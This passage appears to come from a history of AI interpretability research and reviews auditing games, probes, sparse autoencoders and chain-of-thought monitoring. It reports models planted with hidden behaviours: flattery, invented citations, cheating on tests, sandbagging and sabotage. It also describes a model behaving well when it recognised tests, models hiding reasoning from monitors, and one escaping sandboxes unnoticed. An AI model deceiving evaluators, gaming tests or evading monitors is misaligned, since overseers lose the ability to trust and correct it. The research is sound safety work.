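In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, they trained one model more strongly than the other not to confess to the behaviour.

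The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
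| A helper that made the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushed the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. The honesty tool hurt the audits because target models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

Interpretability tools helped most with the easiest targets, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these targets, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit for any type of target.

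Interpretability looks better in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But two of the outside tools succeeded in 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

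In that second case, the tool found relevant evidence but the auditor failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as AI auditors improve, so their results may underestimate what interpretability could contribute with a stronger model as the auditor. The outside tools would presumably benefit from a better auditor too.

In all these games, the auditor is told that something is wrong, but a real audit also has to clear harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included harmless models. A team looking for models that hid their abilities misjudged most of the harmless ones, and tools that read activations also raised false alarms.

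### Google DeepMind and the simpler alternatives

Researchers at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to test this on recognizing harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some disguises and tested them on others.

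The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes an activation vector x and computes

score = w · x + b

The detector flags the request if the score is high enough. Labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant b. The rival detector had the same form but used the activations of a few autoencoder features instead of x. The researchers expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to work better on requests disguised in new ways, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

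The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new disguises, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

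The features did help the team notice flaws in its own data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless requests. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched this kind of success using simple methods without an autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

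These results are serious evidence against the most popular interpretability tool, but the comparison with linear probes matters less for auditing than it first appears, because a probe needs labelled examples of the problem and an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong has none. The experiment may also have tested autoencoders less than it tested the doubtful assumption that detectors built from a few concepts cope better with new cases. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority but still valued autoencoders for exploring mysterious failures, citing the Marks game as an example.

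The Google DeepMind team later changed its aims more broadly. Nanda (2025) presented two new posts on the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December 2025. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It would now judge its work by results on measurable tasks and start with the simplest method that might succeed. One reason it gave was disappointing progress. It noted, for example, that autoencoders still failed to capture part of a model's activations and that this error showed no sign of going away.

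With this post, one of the best-resourced groups in the field rejected the Clarity team's most ambitious hope, which was to translate a whole network faithfully. The post didn't reject looking inside models, and it accepts complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. A commenter objected that researchers can rarely predict the uses of an important discovery, so judging work by near-term tasks might steer them away from the most valuable science. The objection is reasonable for basic research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a tool that already works.

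### Audits before release

DeepMind's main example of useful work was an audit at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it detected one.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition. In outline, they compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one not. The difference is a direction v, which they subtracted from the activations h while the model worked:

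h′ = h − α · v

Here α sets the strength of the change. With the recognition partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

This is the best evidence in this area that access to a model's internals can correct a false result from behavioural tests. The researchers only partly understood the model and needed only one direction, and autoencoder features worked no better. However, v might contain something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. DeepMind doubted this but considered it important to check.

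Other parts of Anthropic's audits rely on behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the company's usual procedure on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it. An AI system generated about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in real audits, had two hours to judge the models without knowing which were saboteurs.

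Bowman sorted all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur. The AI system's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The collection included conversations in which the other two sabotaged their work, but these were hard to notice once the system had summarized them along with thousands of others. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

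The test is reassuring about saboteurs that don't try to hide, but interpretability is least needed for catching those. The *AuditBench* results of February 2026 fell far short of the goal Amodei had set Anthropic, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### What a planted flaw can show

Because researchers know what they planted, they can count how often an auditor misses it. But the count applies only to planted flaws, which differ from natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a language model, while a flaw that develops during the whole of training may be spread more widely.

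Other differences work in the opposite direction. The *AuditBench* models had learned to resist questioning, whereas nobody trained InceptionV1 to hide that it treated noodles as evidence for a wok. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

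The effect on a release decision can be large. Suppose a model has a probability p of containing a dangerous flaw, and an audit detects such a flaw with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability of a flaw is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before an audit, that a model has a flaw. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on the easiest group of models, and at that rate a clean audit would lower the probability to 1.4%. On the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and at that rate a clean audit would lower it only to 8%. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which group a model with a flaw from ordinary training would resemble.

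A tool that fails on planted flaws that are easier to find than natural ones probably won't do better on a real model, while success shows only that it can find flaws of the planted kind. Interpretability must also find flaws that questioning misses if it is to serve as a separate check, and the planted-flaw experiments contain few clear examples of this. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a better example because the model's flaw arose in training. But the audit had no known answer to compare the 8% with, so it couldn't establish how much misbehaviour remained hidden.

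## Staff and publications after the move to Anthropic

The Clarity team devised its auditing game at OpenAI, but other groups, especially Anthropic, published results from such games. Olah moved to Anthropic at the end of 2020. OpenAI published very little new interpretability research for about two years afterwards, then resumed with mostly different people.

### Who left and who stayed

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do more research and less product development. The announcement doesn't mention Olah or interpretability. OpenAI also gave Mira Murati responsibility for research, product and partnerships, as part of an effort to integrate research, products and safety.

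Seven people at OpenAI wrote the circuits articles: the six authors of *Zoom In* and Chelsea Voss. The author lists of later papers give a rough idea of where they went:

| Person | Employer after the split | Later public work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Anthropic | Interpretability of language models |
| Shan Carter | Anthropic | Interpretability of language models |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Explanations of GPT-2's neurons |
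| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | The image generator DALL·E, explanations of GPT-2's neurons, sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 |
| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | DALL·E, GPT-4 |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| Ludwig Schubert | Unclear | Circuits articles of 2021, which he had begun earlier |

The table can be misleading about timing. OpenAI presented DALL·E in early January 2021, so Goh and Voss must have worked on it while Clarity still existed. Carter may have left OpenAI before the split, since Olah had already said in mid-2020 that he was working elsewhere. Even so, at least four of the seven stayed at OpenAI, and only Cammarata and Goh appear on its later interpretability papers.

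Jacob Hilton, the first author of the CoinRun study, wrote in August 2022, when he still worked at OpenAI, that most interpretability research there had stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's former team remained, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability. Hilton had worked with the team. Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of his post, which makes it less likely that he exaggerated a loss that reflected badly on the company.

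According to Hilton, the main alignment group outside interpretability, which worked on oversight, had seven members at the time of the split. Four were still at OpenAI in 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. A commenter objected that these numbers were literally true but misleading, because many people who cared about safety had worked in engineering and other roles and had left with Amodei. Hilton added a note that the numbers did not give a complete picture. Still, they show that oversight research had enough people to continue, whereas interpretability had depended heavily on one leader.

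Nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI decided to end the work. Hilton thought researchers there largely chose their own directions, and he expected management to welcome anyone talented enough who wanted to lead a new alignment effort. If he was right, interpretability stopped because nobody took Olah's place. Research organized around one person's programme runs this risk even in a company that supports it.

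### The 2022 plan

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, described an approach with three main parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. One example of the second part was a model that criticized its own summaries. With the model's help, people found 50% more flaws, even in summaries that other people had written to be plausible but wrong.

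The plan mentioned interpretability only in a list of its limitations. OpenAI acknowledged there that the plan gave too little emphasis to interpretability and robustness, "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in", and invited researchers in those areas to apply for jobs. This admission agrees with Hilton's account and came from people responsible for the research, including Jan Leike, who would soon lead a much larger safety effort.

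The same list included the admission that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, the feedback that a system learns from. All three parts of the plan were ways to improve or use that signal. If the signal failed in a way that neither people nor their AI assistants could detect, the plan would provide no separate check, which is what the Clarity team had hoped to supply.

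OpenAI published the circuits articles and the CLIP study between January and April 2021, after Olah's departure, but he was an author on them and much of the work was done before he left. OpenAI's next major interpretability result came in 2023.

### Explanations written by GPT-4

That year, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its best language model, to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Cammarata and Goh were among the researchers. The method had three steps:

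1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and new text, and guesses the neuron's activation on each word.
3. The software compares the guesses with the real activations. The more closely they rise and fall together, the higher the explanation's score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the third word is "puppy". GPT-4 might guess 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the explanation "words about dogs", which gives a correlation of about 0.97 with the real activations. It might guess 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0 from "words about food", which gives a correlation of −0.32. The first explanation gets a high score although it misses the weak response to the fifth word.

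This responded to the objection that people could never work through a large network neuron by neuron. But most of the explanations scored poorly, partly because a short phrase rarely captures everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. A good score also shows only that the explanation predicts when a neuron fires. It gives no information about the weights that make the neuron fire, which were the main subject of the circuits articles.

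In the same year OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave scalable oversight and interpretability as examples of areas where researchers must decide which experiments to run, and he hoped AI systems would eventually help with such decisions. For a time, then, OpenAI pursued interpretability and oversight within one programme.

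In June 2024 OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. It keeps a fixed number of features active at once, like the type Bozoukov later used on InceptionV1. Anthropic had published autoencoders with up to 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet in May, according to the research blog DeepScience. OpenAI was thus again working on the same problem as Olah's group, at a similar scale. The totals don't show which company understood its model better, because researchers choose the number of features before training.

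OpenAI had already dissolved the Superalignment team in May, after Sutskever and Leike left, and Leike had joined Anthropic. One of the team's larger results therefore came out after the team had ended.

### A persona inside GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI was using autoencoders to explain emergent misalignment, in which a language model given extra training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's researchers found the same effect with other kinds of training data, during reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training.

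To find the cause, they compared a model before and after the extra training. This was the model diffing that the Clarity team had hoped to develop in 2019, with autoencoder features in place of neurons. In outline, they computed for each feature

change = average activation after the extra training − average activation before it

They then examined the features that had changed most and tested whether these affected the model's behaviour. They used a single autoencoder with 2 million features, trained on a middle layer of the original GPT-4o model. This largely avoided the old problem of matching features between two versions, but an autoencoder trained on the original model may miss something that only the extra training created.

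Among the features that had become more active, OpenAI found one that seemed to represent a type of character that behaves badly, and called it a misaligned persona. The fairly simple explanation for the broad misbehaviour was therefore that bad examples in one area taught the model to play such a character everywhere. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that had become less active. Several represented helpful assistants, and the researchers found that these were causally linked to good behaviour.

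A feature can change a great deal without affecting a particular answer, so OpenAI's interpretability team used attribution, which estimates each feature's influence, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). Olah and others had used attribution on photographs in 2018.

These studies are more realistic than many auditing games in one respect, because nobody trained the model to misbehave in unrelated conversations. But the researchers already knew that it misbehaved in them, and they had an undamaged version for comparison. An auditor with only the finished model would have had to notice the persona feature among 2 million others.

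### Training a network that people can read

The Clarity team had studied InceptionV1 partly because it looked easy to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025) describes an attempt to make networks that are easy to understand. OpenAI trained small language models with a design like GPT-2's so that the great majority of their weights were zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

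The researchers gave these models simple tasks and, for each task, removed as much of the model as they could without making it fail. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one. The remaining circuit does this in four steps:

1. It records single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
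2. Two neurons turn these into one signal for "any quotation mark" and another for which kind it is.
3. At the end of the string, an attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its kind.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

Attention lets a language model bring information forward from earlier words. It gives each earlier word a score s and converts the scores into shares:

share of word i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all the words)

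Suppose the opening mark scores 5 because of the "any quotation mark" signal, and three other words score 0. The opening mark's share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 98%. If the second signal is −1 for a single mark and +1 for a double one, the model copies about −0.98 and predicts a single mark. (The numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the real circuit.)

This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. The second test showed that the circuit was necessary, which went further than the hand-built curve detectors, which showed only that the team's rules were enough to produce similar behaviour. The researchers could only partly explain how the model handled a somewhat harder task, tracking a variable's type, but their explanation still predicted some of what the model did.

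Setting more of the weights to zero made the circuits simpler and the model less capable. With a larger model, the researchers could get both simpler circuits and more capability. But sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and OpenAI's were far smaller than the ones it sells. An explanation of a sparse model also doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary model that gives the same answers. The researchers hoped to extract sparse circuits from existing models, which would be more useful to an auditor. OpenAI has released the weights of all the sparse models in its experiments, and Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) has a viewer for browsing the neurons of one of them.

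The company called this "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that reverse-engineering had so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Modern reasoning models work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before answering. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called such monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

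For the method to work, OpenAI rewards a model for the results of its reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. According to Pachocki, the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from such pressure. Olah and his colleagues had warned of much the same problem with interpretability interfaces in 2018.

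Reading a model's chain of thought has advantages over reading its weights because it needs no special tools and works on the largest models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. But the chain of thought is itself model output, and it may leave out part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, calls the method a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle.

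In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought when asked to, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training and longer reasoning reduced it. A month later, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) still called chain-of-thought monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

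By September, Pachocki had written that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing anything down.

In November Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI with Pachocki as one of the authors, traced some of these changes to their causes. Models reason better in silence if their first stage of training, on large amounts of text, has given them a lower perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word:

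perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a probability of 1/5 would give a perplexity of 5. Developers work hard to lower this number because doing so makes models better at almost everything. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the connection and asks all leading companies to publish their figures.

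The study also found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. This is hard to reconcile with the March result, where additional training reduced that control. Perhaps the kind of training matters more than the amount. A safety argument based on the March finding would have been out of date within eight months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported similar changes in December. Its announcement, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concluded that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), said some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

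The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can miss any plan a model can work out without writing it down, and the limit on such plans has apparently risen several times over.

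AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and models still had difficulty keeping specified content out of very long chains of thought.

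OpenAI's main check on its models is therefore weakening, and the company can't easily prevent this because the improvements responsible also make the models more useful. Pachocki hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations. Such monitors would inspect activations, as Clarity wanted to, but they might not explain them. A monitor can learn to recognize an activation pattern that accompanies lying without anyone knowing what the pattern means.

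### Language models at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Olah's programme moved from studying images to studying language. Amodei recalls that the founders decided to make interpretability central to the company. In 2021 they worked out some of the mathematics for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and quickly found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. They also found neurons with clear meanings, as in InceptionV1. But most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas, which blocked progress until the company adopted sparse autoencoders.

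The autoencoders let researchers change a model as well as describe it. Anthropic strengthened one feature to produce "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of the total.

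By 2025 researchers at Anthropic were connecting features into circuits again. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates one for Austin. This is the same kind of explanation as the earlier one of a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. As with that earlier work, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand. Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

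In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. Training minimizes the average of

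‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers scored this on how much it improved on always guessing the average vector, with 0 meaning no improvement and 1 meaning perfect. The models in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could end up using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of text and then penalized the writer for drifting too far from ordinary language. The descriptions still contain made-up details, such as a king who doesn't appear in a passage about a historical dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true.

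The method was already useful in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The example is strong because the researchers could check the explanation against the data.

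Another test examined cause and effect. While Claude was planning to rhyme a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The researchers also gave the method to AI auditors to investigate the model from the Marks game. These auditors did better than those without the method, and they could succeed even without the training data that had helped the human teams. However, researchers had planted the flaw.

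The descriptions can also show when Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't write so, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss. Anthropic's method may therefore become more useful as written reasoning becomes less informative, provided that auditors can tell which parts of the descriptions are invented.

This paper's author list is relevant to the separation of interpretability from oversight. It includes Hubinger, who recorded Olah's views in 2019, a Daniel M. Ziegler, apparently the engineer who had explained learning from human feedback while at OpenAI, and a Dan Mossing. In an undated profile for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, Dan Mossing of OpenAI wrote, "I lead the interpretability team at OpenAI." Mossing was still publishing with that team in December 2025. If this is the same person, as seems likely, two heads of OpenAI's interpretability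 research have now moved to Anthropic.

### Safety inside research

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in 2026. The Next Web reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and play an earlier role in decisions about them. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research department has less independence and less power to delay a product.

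Both arguments apply to interpretability. Researchers who work closely with a model's developers can get its weights early and compare versions during training, which model diffing requires. But an audit is worth less if the auditor's manager is also responsible for finishing the model on time. The Clarity team avoided part of this conflict because it mostly studied an old Google network that OpenAI had no plans to sell. But for the same reason, its findings could not delay an OpenAI product.

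Some of the other reorganizations have little to do with interpretability. OpenAI closed its mission alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web describes the team as the successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its seven employees were tasked with promoting the company's mission, so closing it probably didn't end any interpretability research.

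### A gap or a relocation

Hilton's statement, the 2022 plan and the publication record are strong evidence that OpenAI paused its interpretability research for about two years, from early 2021 to 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. It did not publish the weights of its main language models, so researchers at Anthropic could not examine their internals. If those models had flaws that could only be found that way, the people best prepared to look for them were working for a competitor or on other subjects.

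The methods seem to have suffered much less. Anthropic published its work on superposition and autoencoders, and OpenAI's researchers later cited it as a basis for their own. By 2025 Amodei could also point to interpretability teams at several AI companies, as well as startups, nonprofits and academics. Some of the newer work revives the Clarity team's original approach. For instance, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that the neurons in one part of a language model describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traces circuits through those neurons.

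Whether the move hurt the field depends on what Olah's group would have done at OpenAI. Amodei credits Anthropic with turning interpretability toward language models, but he is its chief executive. OpenAI already had GPT-3 in 2020, and the team's study of CLIP had begun to connect images with words, so Clarity might well have made the same turn. It might also have remained a group of five or six people in a company with other priorities. In 2025 Amodei urged OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, so he evidently didn't think the move had made its efforts unnecessary.

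It therefore seems reasonable to say that the ideas moved to Anthropic, but not that Anthropic took over checking OpenAI's models. A better method at one company protects another company's users only if that company adopts it and has people who can use it.

The publication record is an imperfect guide to both points. A company may examine its models and publish nothing because the results are negative or reveal too much about a product. Olah had also expected interpretability to help build stronger models, and a company would have commercial reasons to keep such findings to itself. Papers also can't show how many people worked on a subject. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers in 2022 but gave no figure for interpretability. His statement that "most" of the research had stopped is better evidence than a count of papers because he could see unpublished work, though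 some research may have continued. The same uncertainty applies now. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was "actively pursuing" monitors with access to activations, but he didn't say how many people were working on them or how well they worked.
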